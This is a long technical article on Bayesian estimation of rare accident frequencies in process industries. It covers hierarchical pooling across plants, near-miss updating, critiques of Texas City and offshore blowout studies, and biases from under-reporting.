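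Such networks have been slow to enter ordinary practice. DNV, a Norwegian risk consultancy, noted in an undated internal study that they were still rare in its risk and reliability services. One obstacle is the number of probabilities they need. A barrier that depends on five two-state nodes needs 32, one for each combination of states, most of which may never occur at a given plant. Khakzad Rostami acknowledges that good data for his methods are often hard to obtain, and he recommends hierarchical Bayesian methods, which can draw on the records of similar plants.

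## How can data from other plants help when one plant has too few events?

At its revised rate of demands, the interlock in the reactor example would have to work for about 230 years without a failure to halve its estimated failure probability. A company with 230 such reactors could collect the same evidence in one year if the interlocks are alike. If a few of them have corroded relays, the combined record gives an average failure probability, which is too low for those few.

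An engineer with records from several plants could use complete pooling, which means dividing the total number of events by the total years of operation as if the plants were identical. The engineer could instead estimate each plant's rate from its own record alone, but a new plant has almost no record to use. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It gives each plant its own rate but assumes the rates come from a shared distribution, which the engineer estimates from all the records. Kelly and Smith (2009), in *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment*, argue that an analysis has to include the differences between data sources to represent the total uncertainty properly.

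### The model and a three-plant example

Suppose plant i has had xᵢ events in tᵢ years. The model has three levels:

xᵢ ~ Poisson(λᵢ × tᵢ)

λᵢ ~ Gamma(α, β)

α, β ~ a top-level prior

In the first line, events at plant i arrive at random at the plant's own rate λᵢ. In the second, the plants' rates come from one gamma distribution with mean α/β. The engineer chose α and β in the single-plant method, but here they are unknown, and the third line gives them a prior. For barriers, the binomial and beta distributions replace the Poisson and gamma.

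For given values of α and β, the estimate for plant i is (α + xᵢ)/(β + tᵢ), as in the single-plant method. This is a weighted average of the plant's own rate, xᵢ/tᵢ, and the shared mean. The weight on the plant's own rate is tᵢ/(β + tᵢ), which increases the longer the plant has run.

Suppose three plants have recorded their losses of cooling water, and the shared mean is 0.35 a year. The table gives the estimated yearly rate for each plant.

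| | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 8 in 40 years | 10 in 20 years | 2 in 2 years |
| Each plant alone | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Complete pooling | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Hierarchical, plants very different (β = 1) | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Hierarchical, plants moderately different (β = 10) | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Hierarchical, plants nearly alike (β = 100) | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

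With β = 10, plant A's own rate has a weight of 80% in its estimate, while plant C's has only 17%. Plant C's estimate therefore falls by more than half, and plant A's barely changes. A fourth plant with no record would start with an estimate of 0.35.

### How much the top-level prior matters

The three hierarchical rows differ only in β, which controls how alike the plants are. In principle, β can be estimated from the records. The three records together are about equally probable with β = 10 and β = 100, and about one-eleventh as probable with β = 1. This is evidence that the plants are not very different, but it isn't enough to tell whether they are moderately different or nearly identical.

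With only three plants, the estimate for plant C depends on the top-level prior. Equal prior probabilities for the three values of β give 0.43. Putting 90% on β = 1 and splitting the rest gives 0.58, and putting 90% on β = 100 gives 0.37. A full analysis would also have to estimate the shared mean from the same three plants.

Analysts often choose a top-level prior that looks neutral. *Modeling Rare Events Under Uncertainties* (El-Gheriani, 2017) uses Gamma(0.0001, 0.0001) for each parameter of the shared distribution. This prior has a mean of 1, but more than 99% of its probability lies below one ten-billionth. It also allows values in the thousands, which would make the sources practically identical.

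Her first example is a device with failure records from ten sources, ranging from no failures in 140 demands to 10 in 150. The hierarchical model gives a mean failure probability of 2.1%, compared with 1.8% for the plain average of the ten rates. She calls the 2.1% the "precise value", but its 95% interval runs from 0.009% to 8.4%. The width of that interval is the most useful part of the result, because it measures how uncertain the failure probability is for an eleventh device of the same type.

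She then adds an eleventh source with 7 failures in 125 demands, a rate of 5.6%, and estimates its failure rate at 2.6%. An estimate this low requires the other ten sources to carry a weight of several hundred demands. A distribution as wide as hers carries a weight of about 50, which would give between 4% and 5%. Her estimate is probably too low because she updates with the means of the two beta parameters. In a few simulated cases the sources are almost identical, which makes the parameters very large and pulls up their means. She also compares her 2.6%, which describes the new device, with the average of all eleven sources, which describes a typical device.

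Her second example is a bow-tie of the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, with illustrative data from ten sources on four causes of a gas leak. The hierarchical model gives a chance of losing the rig with fatalities of about one in 2,300 a year, and the plain averages give one in 2,100. After a further round of data, the hierarchical estimate falls to one in 3,400, while the estimate from plain averages rises to one in 1,500.

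El-Gheriani treats the gap between the hierarchical model and a plain average as evidence for the model, but the average is a weak baseline because it gives a source with one year of data as much weight as a source with six. Dividing each cause's total events by the total 24 years of operation gives a rate within about 3% of the hierarchical model's for three of the four causes. For the fourth, communication failures, this gives 0.75 a year, compared with 0.99 from the hierarchical model.

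### Incident rates by company

Hierarchical and other Bayesian models need records from many plants, and the United States has several public sources. Meel, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) used reports to the National Response Center in *Operational risk assessment of chemical industries by exploiting accident databases*. AIChE describes its database as an online tool for submitting and sharing incident reports.

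Meel and colleagues modelled the rate of incidents at individual chemical and petrochemical companies and revised it using Bayes' theorem. They also estimated how likely each cause was, such as equipment failure or operator error, and which equipment was likely to be involved. Their predictions for specific plants and chemicals differed from those for the whole industry, so complete pooling would have misled at least some companies.

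They checked the model by cross-validation, fitting it to part of the records and predicting the rest. This is possible because releases and spills are common. The check tests how well the model predicts the number of reports, which also depends on a company's size and how readily it reports. It can't test the estimated frequency of a disaster that isn't in the records.

For large losses they used extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the events above some threshold and extends it to sizes that nobody has observed. This assumes that the largest accidents follow the same pattern as the smaller ones above the threshold. They then combined the frequency of incidents with the distribution of losses to estimate how much capital was at risk within an industry.

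### Offshore spills

Plants need each other's data most where large accidents are rarest. *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* notes that when the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster set out to prevent future spills, the historical record contained few large spills and none close to that size.

The simplest approach is to pool all the data. BOEM, the US agency that manages offshore leasing, treats spills as random events at a fixed rate per barrel of oil handled. If there were one large spill for every 2 billion barrels, a field expected to handle half a billion would have a 22% chance of at least one. Two fields that handle the same volume get the same estimate, however well they are run. For a catastrophic spill of more than about a million barrels, the agency has estimated a return period of 165 years by fitting an extreme-value model to each year's largest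 spill from 1964 to 2012. Those years include Deepwater Horizon, and a single spill that large strongly affects the fitted curve.

In *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, Yang, Khan and Lye (2013) applied a hierarchical model to precursor counts, with Deepwater Horizon as the case study, and compared it with a conventional Bayesian calculation. They prefer the hierarchical model because it can use indirect data, represents the differences between sources, and responds more strongly to changes in the precursor counts.

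The last of these advantages is doubtful. In the three-plant example, the estimate for plant C responds most strongly to its own record when β = 1, because the shared distribution is then weak. A more sensitive estimate follows real changes sooner, but it also follows chance fluctuations. Whether it is more accurate depends on how much the sources differ. The method in *Risk assessment of rare events*, by Yang, Khan and colleagues, also covers the consequences of an accident, which earlier precursor methods had mostly left out.

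### Accidents and near accidents in one likelihood

An older way to link accidents and near accidents is to treat every accident as a lesser incident that got worse. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* applies this to core melts, with priors based on extensive engineering judgement. Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014), in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*, link accidents and near accidents through a multinomial likelihood in a hierarchical model, which they apply to offshore blowouts.

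The multinomial distribution extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. Suppose a kick, the unwanted flow into a well described earlier, can end in control, a leak or a blowout, with probabilities θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. The probability that n kicks end in these ways n₁, n₂ and n₃ times is

[n! / (n₁! × n₂! × n₃!)] × θ₁^n₁ × θ₂^n₂ × θ₃^n₃.

The three probabilities must add up to 1, so each kick that ends in control or a leak is also evidence about blowouts. How that evidence changes the blowout estimate depends on the prior. Suppose the engineers expect 90% of kicks to end in control, 9% in a leak and 1% in a blowout, and then observe 50 kicks and no blowouts. The table shows the revised chance that a kick becomes a blowout under two priors that both start at 1%.

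| Record | Dirichlet prior worth 100 kicks | Separate priors for two barriers, each Beta(10, 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 controlled, 5 leaks | 0.67% | 0.95% |
| 30 controlled, 20 leaks | 0.67% | 1.67% |

With the Dirichlet prior, which is usually paired with a multinomial likelihood, only the total number of kicks matters, so twenty leaks give the same estimate as five for the same number of kicks. The extra leaks make the first barrier look worse, but each one is also a success for the last barrier, and the two effects cancel exactly. With the separate priors, the engineers already know more about the last barrier, so its successes change their estimate of it less, and the twenty leaks raise the overall estimate. The multinomial likelihood alone therefore doesn't determine whether a severe near miss counts as a warning.

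Khakzad and colleagues report that their method outperformed conventional approaches. Researchers have also combined a hierarchical model with an event tree for blowouts in the Gulf of Mexico. They used records from various drilling rigs of kicks, leaks and failures of blowout preventers, the large valves that close a well in an emergency. The distributions shared across rigs then serve as priors for a particular rig, and researchers update them with that rig's own near misses.

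From a plain count, Marine News (2015) puts the probability of a blowout between 0.00241 and 0.00479 per well, or one in 415 to one in 209 (the article prints 290 instead of 209). Holand's *Reliability of Deepwater Subsea BOP Systems and Well Kicks* covers 259 deepwater wells that companies began drilling in the Gulf between 2007 and 2009. At Marine News's rates, those wells would produce about one blowout, so a direct estimate from them would rest on a single event or none. Researchers turned to precursors because the same wells provide records of kicks and blowout preventer failures.

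### From 137 fires to one facility

Halim (2019), in *Cumulative Risk Assessment to Analyze Increased Risk Due to Impaired Barriers*, applied the approach to human and organisational causes, such as departures from procedure and poor communication. She used 137 investigation reports from the US offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, on fires between 2004 and 2016. Of these fires, 68% happened during production.

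She and her colleagues read each report, listed the factors that had contributed to the fire, and worked out the operating time between occurrences of each factor. Because the rates were not constant, she used a power law, in which the rate after time t is proportional to t^(b−1). A factor becomes rarer over time if b is below 1 and more common if b is above 1. Two factors, design flaws and inadequate analysis of a job's hazards, became rarer. Most of the others became more common, although changes in reporting can produce the same pattern.

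A hierarchical model turned these histories into generic rates for the whole US offshore industry and predicted when each factor would next occur. Halim then converted the generic fire rates into near-miss rates and updated them with near misses from one facility. She entered the results in a Bayesian network for a unit with several barriers, using weights based on how often the factors had appeared together.

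The conversion matters because the generic data are counts of fires, while the facility's data are counts of near misses. Suppose the generic rate implies one fire from procedural departures every 100 years at a typical facility, and this facility records three near misses of that kind in a year. If there are normally 100 near misses for each fire, the facility's record alone implies a fire about every 33 years. If there are normally ten, it implies one about every three years. The facility can't measure this ratio itself because it has had no fires.

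Halim left out the regulator's panel investigations, which usually cover deaths, serious injuries and major pollution, because their format was too different. Her factors therefore come mostly from less serious fires. If serious fires have a different mix of causes, her generic rates are a poor guide to them.

### Are the plants comparable?

A hierarchical model assumes that, before seeing the records, the engineer has no reason to expect any one plant to be worse than another. Statisticians call such plants exchangeable. They can differ, but an engineer who knows that plant C handles a corrosive liquid and the others don't should not draw its rate toward theirs. He is unlikely to see the difference in the data. If plant C's true rate were 0.35 a year, it would still have two or more events in two years about 16% of the time, so its record is compatible with that of an ordinary plant.

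El-Gheriani makes this objection to the earlier offshore studies. Their precursors came from different regions, types of well and kinds of work, and the Gulf of Mexico blowout counts included some caused by ship collisions and hurricanes. A model of how kicks grow into blowouts does not cover a ship hitting the platform. Holand (2017) sorts losses of well control from 2000 to 2015 by phase of operation, from exploration drilling to abandoned wells. Grouping events this way makes each group more uniform but leaves fewer events in each, which is the problem the engineers were trying to solve.

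Nuclear analysts have the most favourable conditions for sharing data, since their plants are similar and must report. The NRC uses industry-average beta and gamma distributions, based mostly on data from 1998 to 2002, as inputs to its plant risk models. A plant's own record can soon correct these distributions for frequent failures, but not for rare events. Idaho National Laboratory (2007) gives the frequency of a large pipe break in a boiling-water reactor as a gamma distribution with α = 0.47 and β = 69,320 years, a mean of one break in about 147,000 years. Forty years without a break at one plant would lower that mean by less than 0.1%. The β value is equivalent to 69,320 years of experience, several times as long as all the world's reactors have run, so the distribution can't come from counting breaks.

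An engineer who doubts that the generic data fit a plant can keep their mean but give them less weight. *Equipment failure rate updating* recommends "constrained non-informative priors" for this. For a rate, the usual version is a gamma distribution with α = 0.5. In the three-plant example it would be Gamma(0.5, 1.43), which keeps the mean at 0.35 but raises plant C's estimate from 0.46 to 0.73. This keeps the other plants' data from distorting an unusual plant's estimate, but it also gives up most of the information those data could add.

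Data from a large group of plants may not reveal the dangerous ones. Suppose 50 plants have each had two demands on the same type of interlock, and none has failed. The 100 successes put the upper limit on the average failure probability at about 3%. But if two of the plants had interlocks that fail one time in four, and the rest were perfect, the group would have a clean record about a third of the time. The average failure probability would be 1%, and the model would assign roughly the same low figure to every plant, including the two whose interlocks are 25 times worse than average.

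## Have the revised estimates proved right?

No plant runs long enough to confirm its accident frequency, so researchers have tested updating indirectly. They have applied it to a plant that later exploded, reworked older calculations, and forecast events common enough to count. The best-known test uses the unit that exploded at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005.

### Texas City in hindsight

The explosion happened while operators were restarting the raffinate splitter, a 52-metre distillation tower that separates a hydrocarbon mixture into light and heavy parts. They overfilled it because a level transmitter gave false readings. The relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, which collects such discharges. The drum had no flare to burn them off, and a geyser of flammable liquid escaped and ignited. Kalantarnia went back to 1994 and asked whether updating would have given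 a warning.

Her event tree starts with too much feed entering the tower and follows 17 devices to 190 end states, each a process upset, a shutdown or a release. The table gives her starting figures for all 18 events.

| Location | Event and starting probability |
|---|---|
| Feed line | too much feed 0.08 |
| Tower | level transmitter fails 1%; sight glass 10%; high-level alarm 15%; second high-level alarm 15%; level control valve 2%; manual chain valve 20%; three relief valves 1.5% each |
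| Reflux drum | bypass valve fails 2%; relief valve 1.5%; vent and purge valve 2% |
| Blowdown drum | block valve chained open fails 20%; block valve kept closed 20%; high-level alarm 15%; sight glass 10%; emergency shutdown valve 20% |

She gives plant data and expert feedback as the sources. But her models of three units on an offshore platform use the same 0.08 for excess feed, 15% for alarms and 20% for emergency shutdown valves, so at least some of these figures are probably generic.

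She updated the estimates using shutdowns and releases listed in the US Chemical Safety Board's report on the explosion. These are the eight releases and fires.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 February 1994 | A different tower filled with liquid, and its relief valves discharged to the blowdown drum |
| 17 February 1994 | Relief valves on that tower leaked, and vapour escaped from the stack |
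| 27 February 1994 | A third tower's relief valves opened five or six times in four hours |
| 8 May 1995 | Someone left a vent valve on the raffinate splitter open for over 20 hours during a start-up |
| 4 October 1998 | The blowdown stack caught fire in a storm |
| 16 January 1999 | Drained liquid flowed into the sewer, and the drum's high-level alarm did not sound |
| 23 July 2000 | Leaking relief valves on a drier fed a stack fire that burned for five 12-hour shifts |
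| 25 March 2004 | After a brief power loss, the relief valves of the first tower opened again |

Kalantarnia multiplied the probability of a release by an assumed cost of $10 million. This risk rose from $2,590 before any data to $96,600 after eleven years, so the probability rose from 0.026% to 0.97%. She drew a straight line through the yearly values and extended it to year twelve, when the explosion happened. The line gives 0.91%, slightly less than the value for year eleven. She concludes that the accident was predictable and might have been prevented.

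She also made a second forecast, which treats releases as random events and gives 0.96%. It was almost bound to be close to the first, because it uses the slope of the same line as its yearly rate. The 0.96% is also the probability of at least one release at any time in the twelve years, and eight releases had already happened.

Kalantarnia does not compare these probabilities with her own list of releases. The list has eight releases in eleven years, or 0.73 a year, which gives a 52% chance of at least one in the following year. Six of the eleven years had at least one release, which gives a similar estimate of 55%. Both are more than fifty times the model's figure. The model's yearly probabilities for 1994 to 2004 add up to 0.06 expected releases, compared with the eight that happened.

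The end state in the model is any release, and she updated it using releases. A 1% yearly chance might be a reasonable estimate for a fatal explosion, which is much rarer than a release, but that would be a coincidence.

### Where the missing releases went

Much of the gap arises because the tree has only one initiating event. Of the eight entries in the list, only the one from May 1995 mentions the raffinate splitter, and at least five came from other towers or from driers. That equipment discharged to the same blowdown drum, so the drum's barriers faced demands that the tree left out.

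The figures also look like probabilities per upset, although Kalantarnia reads them as yearly. In her appendix, the probabilities of the 190 end states add up to about 1, so they leave out the frequency of excess feed. If that frequency is 0.08 a year, the final estimate becomes one release in about 1,300 years, and the gap is more than ten times wider.

The estimate stays low because the calculation multiplies the barriers' failure probabilities as if they were independent and uses strong priors. The level transmitter's prior carries the weight of 1,100 demands and each relief valve's prior the weight of more than 5,000, so a few releases hardly change the failure probabilities. The appendix table of barrier failures and successes contains only zeros, so readers cannot trace how the eight releases entered the calculation.

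Kalantarnia's cost estimate was also too low. She put a release in the severity class for one death, though her scale has a higher class for several deaths. The explosion cost $1.5 billion, 150 times her assumed figure.

Still, the estimate rose 37-fold, which might have led a manager to act, but whether the rise was a warning depends on what an engineer could have known in 2004. Kalantarnia took the initiating event from the accident report, so the tree contains the sequence that destroyed the unit. An engineer in 2004 would have had to choose it from many others. The data on earlier releases came from the same report, whose investigators had been looking for warnings. Kalantarnia could not get data on process upsets that ended safely, so the record consisted mostly of failures, and the curve would have risen at almost any unit with a similar record.

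### Three units that did not explode

A fair test would also include similar units that never had a disaster. The closest examples in Kalantarnia's thesis are three offshore units: a separator, a compressor and a flash drum (a vessel that separates vapour from liquid). She follows each for five years, using events supplied by safety experts. The modelled risk of a release rose 42-fold for the compressor, 49-fold for the flash drum and about 7,000-fold for the separator. All three increases were larger than the Texas City unit's over eleven years, so ranking the four by increase would have put the refinery last.

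These examples also allow a direct check of the revised estimates, because the tables list every path the events took through the trees. Kalantarnia reports the counts and the probabilities separately, and the last two columns below put them side by side.

| Unit | Events in five years | Releases | Releases per event | Model's final probability of release per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 280 | 0 | 0 | 0.001% |
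| Compressor | 77 | 5 | 6.5% | 0.04% |
| Flash drum | 170 | 8 | 4.7% | 0.19% |

After five releases in 77 events, the compressor model still puts the probability of a release at about one in 2,500, again because of its priors. The compressor's relief valve failed on 20 of 30 demands to open, but its estimated failure probability rose only from 0.15% to 0.19%, because its prior carries as much weight as 53,333 demands. The outlet valve failed on 56 of 69 demands, and its estimate rose from 2% to 11%. Any engineer who saw a relief valve fail on two-thirds of demands would discard the prior.

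The thesis also forecasts the number of excess-flow events, using the negative binomial formula from Meel and Seider. Each year's figure can be read as a forecast for the next. For years two to five, the forecasts for the three units total 8.9 events, compared with 14 that occurred, a gap that could be chance. However, the forecasts and the trees count initiating events differently. The separator's forecast counts two excess flows in five years, while 280 events pass through a tree that begins with an excess flow.

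The gamma prior is also interpreted differently in the two calculations. Kalantarnia multiplies its parameters, 0.2 and 0.4, to get 0.08 excess flows a year for the tree, but the forecasting formula divides them, which gives 0.5. This is the mix-up described earlier between two conventions for the second parameter. If she had used 0.08 throughout, the forecasts would have been even lower.

### Reworking a nuclear calculation

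In her other check, Kalantarnia reworks a 1996 study by Johnson and Rasmuson of the two losses of grid power at US reactors in 1993. Fifteen of her 17 revised branch probabilities match theirs. One of the two exceptions is the relief valve, where their 0.889 is correct and her 0.826 comes from the miscount described earlier.

The probabilities of core damage differ more. Hers add up to about 8 in a million before rounding, and the figures she quotes from the original add up to about 4. Most of the difference comes from one sequence, which she puts at 4.7 in a million against 1.6 in the original. But the original study's branch probabilities also multiply to 4.7 in a million, so the 1.6 is probably a copying error.

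This agreement shows that she can reproduce another team's arithmetic from the same priors and data. It is not evidence that the probability of core damage is right, because both teams could have used the same wrong prior or omitted the same accident sequence.

Kalantarnia also reports a successful prediction, but she checked it against the same data she used to make it. She updated her formula with two losses of power, and it then gave 2.08 for the next year. With a prior this weak, the forecast had to be close to two. A real test would have compared it with the number of losses in 1994.

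### Ten months at a gas plant

Rathnayaka (2011), in *System Hazard Identification Prediction Prevention (SHIPP) Methodology*, applied a similar method to a plant that liquefies natural gas. The event tree has four barriers, which are meant to prevent a release, its dispersion, its ignition and the escalation of a fire. An event is "safe" if the first barrier stops it. Otherwise it is a near miss, a mishap, an incident or an accident, depending on how many of the other barriers fail.

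Rathnayaka updated the barriers' failure probabilities every month for ten months of 2009, and the estimated chance that an abnormal event would become an accident rose from about 1 in 88,000 to 1 in 6,400. Subtracting the prior parameters from the final ones recovers the counts behind the updates, but those counts don't match this rise.

| Barrier | Demands | Failures | Observed failure rate | Revised estimate |
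|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release prevention | 177 | 134 | 76% | 31% |
| Dispersion prevention | 134 | 42 | 31% | 13% |
| Ignition prevention | 42 | 15 | 36% | 11% |
| Escalation prevention | 15 | 2 | 13% | 3.6% |
| All four | 177 | 2 | 1.1% | 0.016% |

The last barrier failed twice, so by the thesis's definition there were two accidents in ten months. The final estimate of 0.016% per event predicts 0.03 accidents in 177 events. Each barrier's estimated failure rate is only 2.4 to 3.7 times lower than the observed rate, because the priors carry as much weight as 300 to 1,900 demands. But multiplying the four barriers' errors makes the accident estimate about 70 times lower than the observed rate.

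Two escalating fires in ten months would be extraordinary for a gas plant, so staff may have classed lesser events as accidents. They may also have left out many upsets that the first barrier stopped, which would explain why that barrier seems to fail three times out of four. Adding those upsets would lower the observed accident rate per event, but the plant would still have recorded two accidents in ten months.

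Rathnayaka also forecast the time until the next event at each level of severity: 3.5 days for a near miss, 12 for a mishap, 30 for an incident and 717 for an accident. The first two forecasts fit the record well, with 92 near misses and 27 mishaps in about 300 days. The accident forecast is much longer than the average wait of about 150 days implied by the two accidents in that period, though with only two events the true average could easily be several times longer.

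The forecast for the eleventh month was 22 abnormal events, with a standard deviation of 5. It was based on monthly totals that ranged from 9 to 47, far more variation than a constant rate of events would produce, and that averaged 13 over the last five months. In a further application to gas liquefaction, Rathnayaka compared forecasts with actual numbers and concluded that the model does better over short periods than long ones, as one would expect if the underlying rate changes over time. Its better performance over short periods is little evidence of how well it forecasts accidents, which it can only do over long periods.

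The refinery cracking unit in an earlier section had the opposite problem, an implausibly high estimated accident rate. So updating can be wrong in either direction, and in all these cases the size of the error depends mostly on how strong the priors are for barriers with little data. An engineer can detect a prior that is too strong by comparing each barrier's revised estimate with its observed failure rate, as in the table above, but none of these tests includes that comparison.

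### Do near misses go with major accidents?

Even with a well-chosen prior, near misses would not help predict major accidents if the two had different causes. Herbert Heinrich, who worked in industrial insurance, proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many safety managers inferred that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in the same proportion. Critics reply that the ratio varies widely between workplaces and hazards, and that small accidents are often unrelated to large ones.

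Near-miss records from a chemical site in Bradford, England, illustrate the first objection. *Developing a Major Hazards Learning Culture* (Beale, 2004) reports that staff entered 414 records in the site's computer system in 2001, 1,380 in 2002 and 2,208 in 2003. Beale attributes the increase to wider use of the system, not to growing danger, and notes that the site's recorded safety performance was improving. An analyst who multiplied the number of records by a fixed ratio would have concluded that the expected number of major accidents had risen fivefold in two years.

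The second objection is that people can count the wrong small events. The company's main measure of risk was the rate of accidents that kept someone off work for more than a day. Bradford had two in 2003: one person slipped on steps on a freezing morning, and another slipped on spilt tea. Beale points out that such accidents are frequent and have little bearing on fires and large chemical releases.

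His main example is the Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia, which blew up in 1998 and left the state of Victoria without its gas supply for over two weeks. The plant had cut its rate of lost-time injuries to zero. But almost the same sequence of events had occurred a month before the explosion, and the management system did not record it as a serious incident.

Texas City had a similar warning. On 12 February 1994, a tower in the same unit filled with liquid, its relief valves opened, and the blowdown drum released a large amount of flammable vapour, which didn't ignite. Eleven years later the same sequence killed 15 people when the vapour did ignite. In Kalantarnia's calculation, the 1994 event is one of eight releases. An engineer who read the description of it would have learned how the accident could happen, which is more useful than a small increase in a probability.

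So near misses are probably good evidence about an accident when they share most of its sequence, and poor evidence otherwise. This supports using an event tree, but the estimate can be no better than the analyst's choice of sequences. In *Avoiding Engineering Catastrophe*, Clay, Kidd and colleagues (2019) studied 464 leaks and similar events reported to the British safety regulator. The underlying cause that investigators listed first was most often a failing in hazard analysis or risk assessment, the same kind of analysis that produces the list of sequences for an event tree.

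### Comparing near-miss rates with generic data

Engineers could also use near-miss records to test the failure rates they use as priors. This was one of Beale's aims, and he gives rates for the Bradford site, which has about 20 plants. In 2002 staff reported 5.8 mechanical failures and 3.0 instrument or control failures per plant, up from 2.3 and 0.6 the year before. Beale doesn't compare these with the generic failure rates.

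The records lack some of the information needed for that comparison. Drums and bulk containers leaked 0.25 times per plant per year, and flanges and gaskets leaked about 0.4 times. Generic sources give leak rates per flange, so the comparison depends on how many flanges a plant has. The Bradford rate is about one leak per flange in 500 years if a plant has 200 flanges, and one in 5,000 years if it has 2,000. The site's staff also recorded nine occasions in two years when an operator didn't respond to an alarm, but Beale doesn't give the number of alarms that operators did answer, so the probability of missing an alarm can't be calculated.

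The generic failure rates may be out of date. Clay and colleagues report that most published sources have not been updated since the 1990s, and they cite an earlier review for the regulator, which found that many risk assessments used inappropriate generic data. In their own records, investigators attributed 45 cases to ageing plant. Many of these were leaks from the body of a pipe, although the team had expected joints and moving parts to fail more. They draw no firm conclusion from so few cases.

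A direct test would compare plants' near-miss rates with their later major accidents, and it would need a very large number of plants. Suppose 1,000 plants run for ten years, and half of them have twice as many near misses as the rest. Suppose also that those plants have twice the risk of a major accident, 2 per 1,000 plant-years instead of 1. They would have about ten major accidents, and the others about five. But if near misses had no connection with major accidents, the plants with more near misses would still have at least ten of the fifteen about 15% of the time by chance. Even 10,000 plant-years of consistent records would probably not settle the question.

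## What distorts the near-miss record?

Near-miss records are hard to keep consistent because the number recorded depends on people's willingness to report near misses as well as on how many happen. The plant also changes while the record accumulates, and some accidents follow paths that are missing from the event tree.

### Near misses that nobody reports

Some of the best evidence on missing reports comes from a Dutch chemical plant that van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004), in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, describe as highly successful at getting staff to report. The plant received about two reports a day and guaranteed that nobody would be punished for making one. But very few of the 50 reports the researchers sampled described operators' own mistakes. The researchers also asked the operators on one of the plant's five shifts to keep a confidential diary for 15 working days.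 In it, 21 operators described 33 mistakes they had made and corrected, and said they would have reported three of them.

The operators wrote that they did not report mistakes because the problem was already known, the system was not meant for such events, or they had corrected the mistake and it had no consequences. Yet they judged that the mistakes could have been as serious as the events the plant normally recorded. None of them mentioned fear or shame, which some managers and safety staff had expected to be a major reason. If the other shifts were similar and three shifts covered each day, operators were correcting six or seven of their own mistakes a day and would have reported fewer than one.

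The missing reports are of cases where a barrier, the operator's own checking, worked. Suppose that, besides the 33 mistakes they corrected, the operators had failed to correct three others and reported all three because they caused damage. The true failure rate would be 3 in 36, or 8%, but the reports would show three failures and only three of the 33 successes, a failure rate of 50%.

Elsewhere, fear of punishment does affect reporting. Tamuz compares two American systems for reporting near collisions between aircraft. A pilot who tells the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that he broke a rule can face enforcement action based on his own report. If he reports the same event to a confidential system that NASA manages, he may receive limited immunity. The number of reports therefore depends on the incentives, and Tamuz warns that it is not a reliable measure of safety. Companies can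 also fail to report events to their regulators, as *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers* (Etienne, 2010) found at a French chemical plant.

### Twice as many reports from the same plant

Suppose the reactor in the earlier worked example has no alarm log, so its engineers rely on staff reports. A campaign to encourage reporting doubles reported upsets from 10 to 20 a year, although the plant has not changed. The effect on the accident estimate depends on which upsets staff had been leaving out. The table starts from the same priors as the worked example.

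| What staff had left out | Reports before: upsets, past first response, past second | Reports after | Accidents per year before | Accidents per year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the upsets of every kind | 10, 2, 1 | 20, 4, 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0064 |
| Only upsets that the first response stopped | 10, 4, 1 | 20, 4, 1 | 0.0035 | 0.0043 |

In the first row, the campaign raises the accident estimate 2.6-fold. In the second row, it raises the estimate by only 22%, because the extra reports raise the estimated frequency of upsets but lower the estimated failure probability of the first response. Missing reports of successes make a barrier look less reliable than it is, but they distort the accident estimate much less than missing reports of every kind.

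Engineers may not know which case they are in. The FAA records an operational error when a US air traffic controller fails to keep aircraft the required minimum distance apart. Recorded errors rose from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed most of the 53% increase to better reporting, including a programme that let controllers report their own mistakes without punishment.

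*FAA's Efforts to Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that part of the rise was probably real. The centres that handle high-altitude traffic had used automatic detection for years, yet their error count rose 39%, from 353 to 489. Another 147 errors were landings in Southern California that the FAA had previously allowed under a waiver. The Department of Transportation said it was unclear whether controllers were making more errors or the FAA was recording them better.

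The published counts are compatible with either a 39% rise in errors everywhere or a rise only at the high-altitude centres. In the first case, the rise and the reclassified landings would explain all but about 30 of the 653 extra errors, so better reporting could explain very few. In the second case, the true increase would have been about 11%.

Two years later the FAA changed how it collected the data, and the annual count rose from 1,895 to 4,394, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. The FAA pointed out that high-risk incidents made up a smaller share of the total than before. But that share can fall because staff report more minor incidents, even if the number of high-risk ones is growing.

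Managers can also distort the count. The Inspector General's investigations in 2005 and 2008 found that managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth radar facility had intentionally recorded controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as "non-events".

### When the reported share is unknown

The expected number of reports is the true rate of near misses multiplied by the share that staff report. Forty reports a year could come from 40 near misses that were all reported or from 400 of which staff reported one in ten. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out that any count is consistent with full reporting, so separating the rate from the share requires further assumptions. A common approach is to give the rate a gamma prior and the share a beta prior.

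If the engineers have no idea of the true rate and treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, the count doesn't change their beliefs about the share. The estimated rate is then the number of reports per year multiplied by the average of 1/share, which is (a+b−1)/(a−1) for a Beta(a, b) prior on the share. The table shows the result for 40 reports in a year.

| Prior for the reported share | Mean share | Estimated near misses per year |
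|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | 80% | 51 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 50% | 90 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 360 |

Ten more years with 40 reports each would not change any of the three estimates. A longer record makes the estimate of yearly reports more precise, but it doesn't help to separate the rate of near misses from the share that is reported.

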